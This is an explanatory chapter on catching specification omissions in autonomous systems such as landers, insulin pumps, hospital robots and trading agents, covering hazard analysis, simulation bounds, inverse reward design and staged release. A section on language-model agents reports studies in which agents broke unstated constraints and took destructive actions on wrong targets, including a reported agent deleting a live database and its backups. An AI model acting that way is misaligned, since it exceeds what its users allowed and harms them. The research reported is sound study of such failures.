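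People also ignore advice that is right. *Overriding of Drug Safety Alerts in Computerized Physician Order Entry* (van der Sijs et al., 2006) found that clinicians overrode 49 to 96 percent of alerts. Many were irrelevant, so overriding them was often reasonable, but the habit makes a serious alert easier to miss. Doctronic's unnecessary referrals could have a similar effect, because a doctor who finds that almost a third of the cases are routine may start to approve them with less care.

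Most of these experiments used written cases or images, with no patient at risk. Doctors treating real patients have more reason to be careful, and often less time. Time is also a problem for anyone who supervises a trading agent. If an agent proposes a trade every five minutes during the 6.5 hours that US exchanges are open, its owner has 78 trades to approve each day. At two minutes each, that takes more than two and a half hours, and most people with a job would either approve the trades without reading them or turn the approvals off.

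## Finding omissions before deployment and correcting them afterwards

People who supervise a running system miss many of its errors, so engineers try to find omissions before anyone depends on it. The methods below are in roughly the order a project would use them, from the first design document to the years after release.

### Stating where the system is meant to work

An operating domain is the stated range of conditions in which a system is meant to work. Writing one down lets a hospital or regulator compare the designers' assumptions with the place where the system will run.

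*CRAB-H* (Eide and Holt, 2026) gives an example domain for a robot that helps a patient move between a bed and a wheelchair. The patient must weigh between 40 and 120 kilograms and be able to signal consent. The floor must not be slippery, the wheelchair must be within 1.5 metres, and the robot needs at least 1.8 metres of clear space around it. The domain excludes patients who are in acute pain or have unstable vital signs, and transfers that use a hoist.

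Each condition needs someone or something to check it, because an unchecked condition does little for the patient, although it protects the manufacturer in a dispute. The robot can measure the distance to the wheelchair, but it may need a care worker to tell it that the patient is in pain.

A domain also includes only the factors its writers thought of. This one doesn't mention drips or catheters, which a transfer could pull out. A ward nurse would probably notice that within minutes, so it helps if people who do the job read it. Someone must also reread it when plans change. When ispace moved its landing site from a plain to a crater, a written domain that said "no cliffs under the approach" might have exposed the gap in the company's simulations.

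### Starting from unsafe actions

Hazard analysis identifies ways a system could cause harm. Traditional methods start with the parts that could fail. Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, developed System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which starts with the system's actions, because a system can cause harm even when every part works as designed.

An STPA team first lists the losses it wants to prevent, such as an insulin pump wearer losing consciousness. It then draws a diagram of who or what controls each process and what feedback each controller receives. For each action in the diagram, the team asks when it would be unsafe to take it, omit it, take it at the wrong time, stop it too soon or continue it too long. Finally, the team works out how each unsafe case could happen. The table applies these questions to the pump.

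| How insulin delivery can be unsafe | Example | Requirement it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| The pump gives too little when the wearer needs insulin | The controller counts insulin that a blocked tube never delivered | Sound an alarm if glucose stays high after several doses |
| The pump gives insulin that does harm | The wearer is about to start a long run | Let the wearer announce exercise, and limit doses until it ends |
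| The pump gives a dose too early | The wearer announces a meal that arrives an hour late | Give part of the dose at first and the rest once glucose rises |
| The pump suspends insulin for too long | The sensor fails during a suspension, so no reading ever ends it | Return to the fixed background rate after a set time |

Because the team started from the action, the alarm in the first row would also work if the insulin had spoiled or the needle had come out, even if nobody had thought of those causes. Specifying the alarm still takes judgement, since glucose can stay high after a large meal and wearers learn to ignore an alarm that sounds too often.

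The method depends on what the team knows, so a team that doesn't know how alcohol affects glucose won't write a row about drinking. The team also has to follow up on what it finds. Mars Polar Lander's engineers listed a premature touchdown signal but did not follow it up properly.

Fallbacks need the same analysis as normal operation. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (Farrell, Luckcuck and colleagues, 2026) describes a drone that inspects underground mines, where there is no GPS. If the drone loses its signal, it is supposed to retrace its path and land. It could hit a wall or mining equipment on the way back, and at worst start a fire or an explosion, so its engineers had to derive safety requirements for the return flight as well.

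### Errors in the requirements of Voyager and Galileo

Early evidence suggests that attention to requirements is worth the effort. In *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems* (1993), Robyn Lutz examined 387 software errors that engineers found while integrating and testing NASA's Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. She separated the errors that could have endangered the spacecraft from the rest and traced both groups to their causes.

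The safety-related errors most often came from differences between the written requirements and the ones the spacecraft needed to work. The other main source was misunderstandings about how the software connected to the rest of the spacecraft.

Lutz could count only the errors that testing revealed, so her figures can't be used to estimate how many omissions survived until launch. Both spacecraft also came from the same laboratory, and their software was written by hand, so the result may not apply to a controller that learned its behaviour. However, the losses of Mars Polar Lander and HAKUTO-R fit the result well.

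### Fault management for HelioSwarm

Spacecraft engineers have often designed the system for normal operation first and later added fault management, the software that detects and handles failures. NASA's *Integrating Model-Based Systems Engineering and Fault Management to Enable Autonomous Space Missions* (2026) calls this a "bandage fix" that leaves two groups of specialists with separate and sometimes inconsistent models of the same spacecraft.

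NASA paid Qualtech Systems to combine the two kinds of model and try the result on HelioSwarm, a planned mission in which a hub and eight small satellites will study turbulence in the solar wind. Engineers described the spacecraft's power, propulsion, communications and other subsystems in a standard modelling language. Software then converted that description into a model of how the parts could fail.

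The software generated two standard analyses from the failure model. A failure modes and effects analysis lists the ways each part could fail and the consequences of each failure. A fault tree shows which combinations of failures could cause a particular bad outcome. The software also recommended changes, such as placing sensors where they would let the spacecraft detect a fault.

Since the analyses come from the design model, engineers can regenerate them whenever the design changes. But the software can analyse only what is in the model. A model that included a rangefinder and its possible breakdowns would still not cover the case where a cliff makes a working rangefinder look broken. The HelioSwarm trial used an early design, and NASA does not report how many problems the trial found that ordinary reviews had missed, so the benefit is plausible but unmeasured.

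### What 1,000 successful simulations prove

Once a design exists, engineers can run it through thousands of simulated cases. Suppose a lander survives all $n$ of its simulated descents. If its real chance of failure on each descent were $p$, it would survive all of them with probability $(1-p)^n$. The largest $p$ that leaves at least a 5 percent chance of such a perfect record is the 95 percent upper bound:

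$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

After 1,000 runs without a failure, the 95 percent upper confidence bound on the failure rate is about 0.3 percent. Lowering that bound to one in a million would take about three million runs without a failure.

The bound assumes that the simulated cases come from the same range of conditions, in the same proportions, as the real ones. If a fraction $u$ of real cases lies outside the simulation and a fraction $f$ of those ends in failure, the overall failure rate can be as high as

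$$(1-u)\,p + u f$$

If 2 percent of real cases fall outside the simulation and half of those fail, the overall failure rate can reach 0.98 × 0.3 + 0.02 × 50, or about 1.3 percent. Running 10,000 simulations instead of 1,000 would lower this only to about 1.03 percent, because the extra runs repeat the kinds of cases the simulation already covers. To reduce the remaining 1 percent, someone has to work out which conditions are missing from the simulation.

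*Integrated Lander-Propulsion-GNC Framework for Autonomous Lunar Powered Descent* (Aklan, Seker and colleagues, 2026) reports an example of such a test. It simulated 1,000 descents of a small test vehicle whose software recalculates its path every 10 seconds. Each run randomly varied the conditions in the table.

| Simulated disturbance | Size |
|---|---|
| Starting position | 10 metres in each direction |
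| Starting velocity | 2 metres per second in each direction |
| Starting mass | 1% |
| Engine thrust | 3% constant error, plus 1% that varies |
| Engine direction | 1 degree constant error, plus 0.5 degrees that varies |
| Fuel efficiency | 2% |
| Strength of gravity | 0.5% |
| Other accelerations | 0.05 metres per second squared |

The runs also included ten rare failures: an engine shutdown, reduced thrust, a power dip, a sensor failure, a stuck thruster, a propellant leak, a jammed engine mount, a computer reset, sloshing fuel and a worn nozzle. Each run had about a 2.5 percent chance of including one of these, so about 25 of the 1,000 runs should have had one. If all ten were equally common, each would have occurred in two or three runs. Even if the lander had survived all 25, its chance of crashing after such a failure could still have been as high as 11 percent.

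The average landing error was less than 12 metres when the software recalculated the path, compared with 147 metres when it calculated the path only once. This is good evidence that recalculating the path corrects for the listed disturbances. These results don't give a failure rate, because Aklan and colleagues report the landing error but not the number of crashes.

Their paper mentions the loss of HAKUTO-R as a reason to build more robust landing software, but the table has no entry for terrain. The failures include a broken sensor but not a working sensor whose readings the software rejects. The simulation also tracks the lander's position but not its rotation, so it could not reproduce Schiaparelli's swinging. These limits are reasonable for a test of path planning, but a company that treated the same 1,000 runs as a test of the whole landing would be relying on the software in conditions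 nobody had simulated.

Tests with real equipment reveal some of what a simulator omits. Farrell and colleagues describe a robotic arm for capturing space debris that had 20 written requirements, including where the gripper should touch the object and how hard it should press. Some requirements that appeared to be met in simulation conflicted with the limits of the physical hardware. But a test rig on Earth doesn't fully reproduce conditions in orbit either, since the equipment is not weightless and the target does not tumble away if the gripper misses.

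### Inferring what the designers meant

All these methods look for omissions. Another approach is to assume that some will remain and have the system treat its objective as incomplete. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) bases this approach on the way designers write a reward and adjust it until the system behaves well in the situations they have in mind. The reward is then good evidence of what they want in those situations but poor evidence elsewhere.

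Let $\tilde w$ be the weights the designers wrote, $w^*$ the weights that would express what they really want, and $\tilde M$ the environment they had in mind. For any path $\xi$, $\phi(\xi)$ counts the things that matter, such as metres driven on gravel. The method assumes that

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) \propto \exp\left(\beta\; \mathbb{E}\left[w^{*\top}\phi(\xi) \mid \tilde w, \tilde M\right]\right)$$

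In words, designers are more likely to write a reward if it leads to behaviour that is good by their real standards in the environment they had in mind. The number $\beta$ represents how good they are at this. If $\beta$ is zero, the written reward carries no information about what they want. The system then applies Bayes' rule to work backwards to the real weights:

$$P(w^* \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M)\, P(w^*)$$

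Suppose a rover's designers set a reward of −1 for each metre of gravel and −3 for each metre of rock. Their test ground had no sand, so nobody set a weight for sand and it stayed at zero. The rover would have driven the same way there whether a metre of sand was really worth +10, 0 or −10, so the tests don't rule out any of these values. On Mars, the rover can reach its target over 100 metres of gravel, or over 40 metres of gravel and 20 of sand.

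| Real value of a metre of sand | Gravel route | Route with sand |
|---|---|---|
| +10 | −100 | +160 |
| 0 (as written) | −100 | −40 |
| −10 | −100 | −240 |

A rover that took the written reward literally would cross the sand, which scores −40, rather than the gravel, which scores −100. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues instead have the system compare the worst case for each route. The worst case is −100 on gravel and −240 on sand, so the rover stays on the gravel. Leaving sand out of the specification can be a serious omission, because rovers can get stuck in it. NASA's Spirit rover got stuck in soft soil in 2009 and never drove out.

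The researchers tested the idea on simulated grid maps. The designers' map contained dirt, grass and a target, and the test maps also contained lava. A system that followed the written reward often drove through the lava, while one that used inverse reward design mostly avoided it. The method worked even when the system had no lava detector and received only 50 raw measurements of each square. It worked less well when software first sorted each square into one of the familiar terrain types, because the software could misclassify lava as safe terrain.

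*Active Inverse Reward Design* (2018) restates what the method requires the system to know in advance, including the rewards the designers could have chosen and how a system would behave under each one. The candidate objectives must also include something close to the real objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues assume that designers make fairly simple errors, and they leave systematic mistakes, which are probably common, to future work.

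Caution can also lead to worse choices. If sand were really worth +10 a metre, the rover would have given up the best route on the map. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues therefore expect the uncertainty to be most useful for deciding what to ask the designers, which is the subject of the 2018 paper. The main complaint in Saisubramanian and colleagues' survey of the field is that the calculations don't scale to large, complex settings.

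The idea may still help with simpler problems. Suppose a trading agent was tested on an exchange that never lent enough for leverage above 3. The agent has no evidence about whether its owner would accept leverage of 40, so it could stay at 3 or ask its owner before borrowing more. A firm could get much the same protection from a written rule against leaving the tested range, if it knew to watch leverage.

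### Learning about side effects from complaints

Some unwanted effects appear only after release, when users start to complain. Saisubramanian, Kamar and Zilberstein (2022), in *Avoiding Negative Side Effects of Autonomous Systems in the Open World*, let a deployed system learn from such feedback without rewriting its original objective. The system collects feedback about its actions, trains a model to predict which other actions people would dislike, and makes a new plan. The new plan solves

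$$\min_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}[\text{penalty}(\pi)] \quad \text{subject to} \quad V(\pi) \ge V^* - \delta$$

$V(\pi)$ measures how well plan $\pi$ does the main task, $V^*$ is the best possible result, and the slack $\delta$ is the largest loss on the main task that the user will accept to reduce side effects.

Suppose a hospital's delivery robot takes 10 minutes by the shortest route, which runs past sleeping patients, and 12 minutes by a quieter one. If the robot is allowed 2 minutes of slack, it learns from complaints to take the quieter route, but with only 1 minute it keeps taking the shortest route and waking patients. To calculate the smallest slack that avoids the side effect completely, the researchers solve the problem once as it stands and once with the offending actions forbidden, then take the difference, which here is 2 minutes.

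The method was tested on simulated tasks such as pushing a box around a room without dirtying a rug. Corrections, in which a person stops the system and shows it a better action, needed the fewest examples. Demonstrations of the whole task didn't always help, because the system learned nothing about places the demonstrator never visited. Asking a person random questions about single actions worked with about 500 answers, which would be a lot for staff on a busy hospital ward to provide.

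The method assumes that the same action in the same situation always causes the same side effect immediately. The system must also be able to detect the relevant feature, so it cannot learn to protect a rug if it cannot tell a rug from a floor. The harm must not be safety-critical.

That last condition follows from the formula, in which the constraint protects the main task and the system reduces harm only as far as the constraint allows. With a slack of 1 minute, the hospital robot would still take its short route even if that route sometimes blocked a resuscitation team. The system also needs examples of bad actions to learn from, and a hospital can't wait for several blocked emergencies. For serious harm, designers should instead set a fixed limit on the probability of harm and have the system do its task as well as it can within that limit.

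Users can sometimes change the system's surroundings instead. Saisubramanian and colleagues mention that Amazon covered skylights in its warehouses because glare interfered with its robots. A hospital could move a robot's charging station so that the shortest route avoids the ward. This approach requires no learning, but it is of little use to someone wearing an insulin pump.

### Whether language models can fill the gaps

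Language models may make some of this work unnecessary if they can infer what an instruction leaves out, or ask about it. Several experiments from 2026 tested this.

In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) gave agents 48 computer tasks, such as setting access permissions on a folder or summarising a log file. Each task had a complete version and versions in which the goal, context or constraints were missing or vague. They combined five models with four harnesses (the software that connects a model to its tools) and ran every version three times with each combination, for 20,160 runs. They judged every result against the complete version of the task.

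| What the agent was not told | Finished the task | Obeyed the constraints | Did both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing missing | 77.0% | 98.7% | 76.5% |
| Goal | 13.8% | 92.5% | 12.5% |
| Context | 21.0% | 91.9% | 19.4% |
| Constraints | 77.5% | 4.7% | 0.0% |

A missing goal or missing context usually stops the work, so the user finds out. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as before but broke the constraints almost every time, so someone who checked only whether the job was done would have noticed no difference. Agents obeyed the constraints more often when they were vague instead of missing, but still in only 46.6 percent of runs.

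The 4.7 percent figure may not carry over to ordinary work, which probably puts fewer forbidden tools within the agents' reach than the researchers did. A new employee might also have broken some of the unstated rules. The five models came from OpenAI, DeepSeek and Z.ai, and OpenAI already had a newer generation when the paper appeared. Greater capability did not obviously help, since the two OpenAI models did best with complete instructions but worst, on average, when something was missing or vague.

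Ji, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Are Guessing*, studied tasks in which a wrong guess can destroy something, such as deleting old files or rolling back a software release. They wrote 2,208 instructions that varied in how clearly they identified the action and its target and in how much damage a mistake could do. The agents ran without asking a person to confirm each step. Across five combinations of agent and model, between 55.8 and 67.8 percent of runs affected something they should not have or went further than necessary. (The paper's introduction gives these as shares of the runs in which the agent acted, and its abstract as shares of all runs.)

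Vague targets such as "the old one" caused most of the actions on the wrong object. The agents acted almost as often when there were signs that a mistake would spread to systems other people relied on, whereas a careful person would check more when the stakes are higher. Ji and colleagues connect their results with a 2026 incident at PocketOS, in which an agent working on a test system reportedly deleted the company's live database and its backups.

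### Whether they ask

A model that can't infer missing information can ask the user for it, but many don't. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) gave three models a tool for asking the user questions and tested each in 100 sessions of office tasks with information missing. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52 percent of sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23 percent, and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 typically asked its first question 43 percent of the way through its actions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 50 percent of the way through. That is early enough when the task is to write a report, but an agent halfway through a series of trades has already spent money.

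In *AM-Bench*, the agents asked for clarification in about 9 to 11 percent of the incomplete tasks with three of the harnesses and 27 percent with the fourth. Nobody answered, so Huang and colleagues estimated the effect of answering by substituting the results from the complete version of the task. The success rate would have risen from 12.5 to 36.6 percent where the goal was missing, but only from 0 to 3.2 percent where the constraints were missing. An agent that can't identify its goal has an obvious reason to ask, but nothing in the task prompts it to ask about a rule it has never seen.

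Telling a model to ask more often doesn't solve this. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given this instruction either asked about every request or asked questions too vague to be useful. Constant questions also tire users, and Ji and colleagues cite a report by Anthropic that users of its coding agent approve 93 percent of the permission requests they see.

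Li and colleagues instead train the model, with a reward for each question that measures how much the user's reply helps:

$$\text{gain} = \log P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{request, reply}) - \log P(\text{right answer} \mid \text{request})$$

If the reply to a question raises the probability of the right answer from 0.2 to 0.8, the reward is log 4, or about 1.4. A vague question that leaves the probability unchanged gets no reward. A second reward is used to train the model when to ask, using requests already labelled as ambiguous or unambiguous. The training therefore covers gaps that someone has recognised, and it is unclear how far the habit of asking extends to other gaps.

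Asking also fails if the person doesn't know the answer or is wrong about it. *When and What to Ask* (2026) gives the example of patients who describe their symptoms vaguely, and separately tests whether models challenge users' confident false statements. Utah's prescription chatbot also depends on patients' answers.

These experiments support writing constraints down rather than relying on a capable model to infer them. Agents that knew the constraints obeyed them in 98.7 percent of runs. Most of those constraints simply prohibited using a tool or a file, which may be why the result is so much better than for the trading limits described earlier, where the models had to do arithmetic. Models might be more useful for finding missing constraints before deployment, when a designer can ask one to list what a draft specification omits and can dismiss a bad suggestion after a minute's reading.

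### Releasing in stages

Some omissions will survive every check before release. A staged release limits how many people are exposed to them at first. Suppose an insulin pump's specification has an omission that seriously harms one wearer in 2,000 in the first month.

| Wearers in the first month | Chance that at least one is harmed | Average number harmed |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 0.05 |
| 1,000 | 39% | 0.5 |
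| 10,000 | 99% | 5 |
| 100,000 | Nearly 100% | 50 |

A manufacturer that starts with 100 wearers and multiplies the number by ten each month will very likely see no injuries in the first month. It will probably find this problem at 10,000 wearers, after about five injuries instead of 50.

This works only if someone connects the injury with the pump. If doctors recognise and report one case in ten, the chance of even one report at the 10,000 stage is only 39 percent. The first wearers also have to resemble the later ones. Volunteers for a new device are often healthier and better at managing their condition, and they may include no distance runners. Harm that takes years to develop will not appear at any stage that lasts a month.

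### Certifying one task at a time

A hospital could also expand a system's use one task at a time. Eide and Holt propose this because the same robot might deliver meals and help patients out of bed, and a mistake in the second task is far more dangerous. Their method would certify a robot for a task after comparing the robot's abilities with a written profile of what the task requires.

The wheelchair profile lists six critical abilities, including force control, detecting distress and detecting a fall. The robot must meet the requirement for each one, so excellent navigation can't make up for poor fall detection. In an invented example, a robot fails, whatever its other scores, because it reaches level 2 of 4 in fall detection and the profile requires level 4.

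If trained evaluators can't agree on how to score an ability, the method doesn't certify it and requires human supervision instead. Eide and Holt use the patient's dignity as an example. They suppose two evaluators reach an agreement score of 0.58, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce. Because the method requires 0.80, a person would have to oversee that aspect of every transfer.

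The proposed tests are small. The robot must catch every fall in at least 15 simulations, but a robot that catches all 15 could still have a true miss rate of nearly one in five. Eide and Holt give this figure and call for operators to keep collecting evidence after deployment. Their paper is a draft from Wybe Labs, a company that sells governance tools. They haven't yet evaluated a robot with the method or published the accident review they used to derive their list of abilities. The method would not replace the European safety assessment for medical devices. It seems most useful for stopping a hospital from treating a certificate for one job as permission for another.

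### Reporting what went wrong

After release, new information about omissions comes mainly from incident reports. US rules require medical device manufacturers to report deaths and serious injuries that their products may have caused, generally within 30 days of learning about them. Lesser harms often go unrecorded, so Saisubramanian and colleagues set up a public collection of side effects from deployed AI systems, and anyone can submit a case through a form. Each entry describes the setting, the effect, and where and when it happened.

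Reports are best at revealing sudden, visible harm. A wearer who faints will probably blame the pump, but one whose potassium has fallen may never suspect the pump. Reports also rarely include how often the system was used without trouble, so a product with ten reports may be dangerous or just widely used.

An organisation can also draw too narrow a lesson from a report, as Knight Capital did after its test-data error in 2011. A better response would be to return to the hazard table, add the unsafe action, and check every system that could take it.

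The correction then needs testing, because it changes the specification and can cause new problems, as DART's late change of gain did. For example, if an insulin pump gets a new exercise rule that withholds insulin, someone who forgets to turn the rule off could have high glucose all night. The pump's designers would have to rerun the earlier simulations, add cases for the new rule, and release the update to a small group first.
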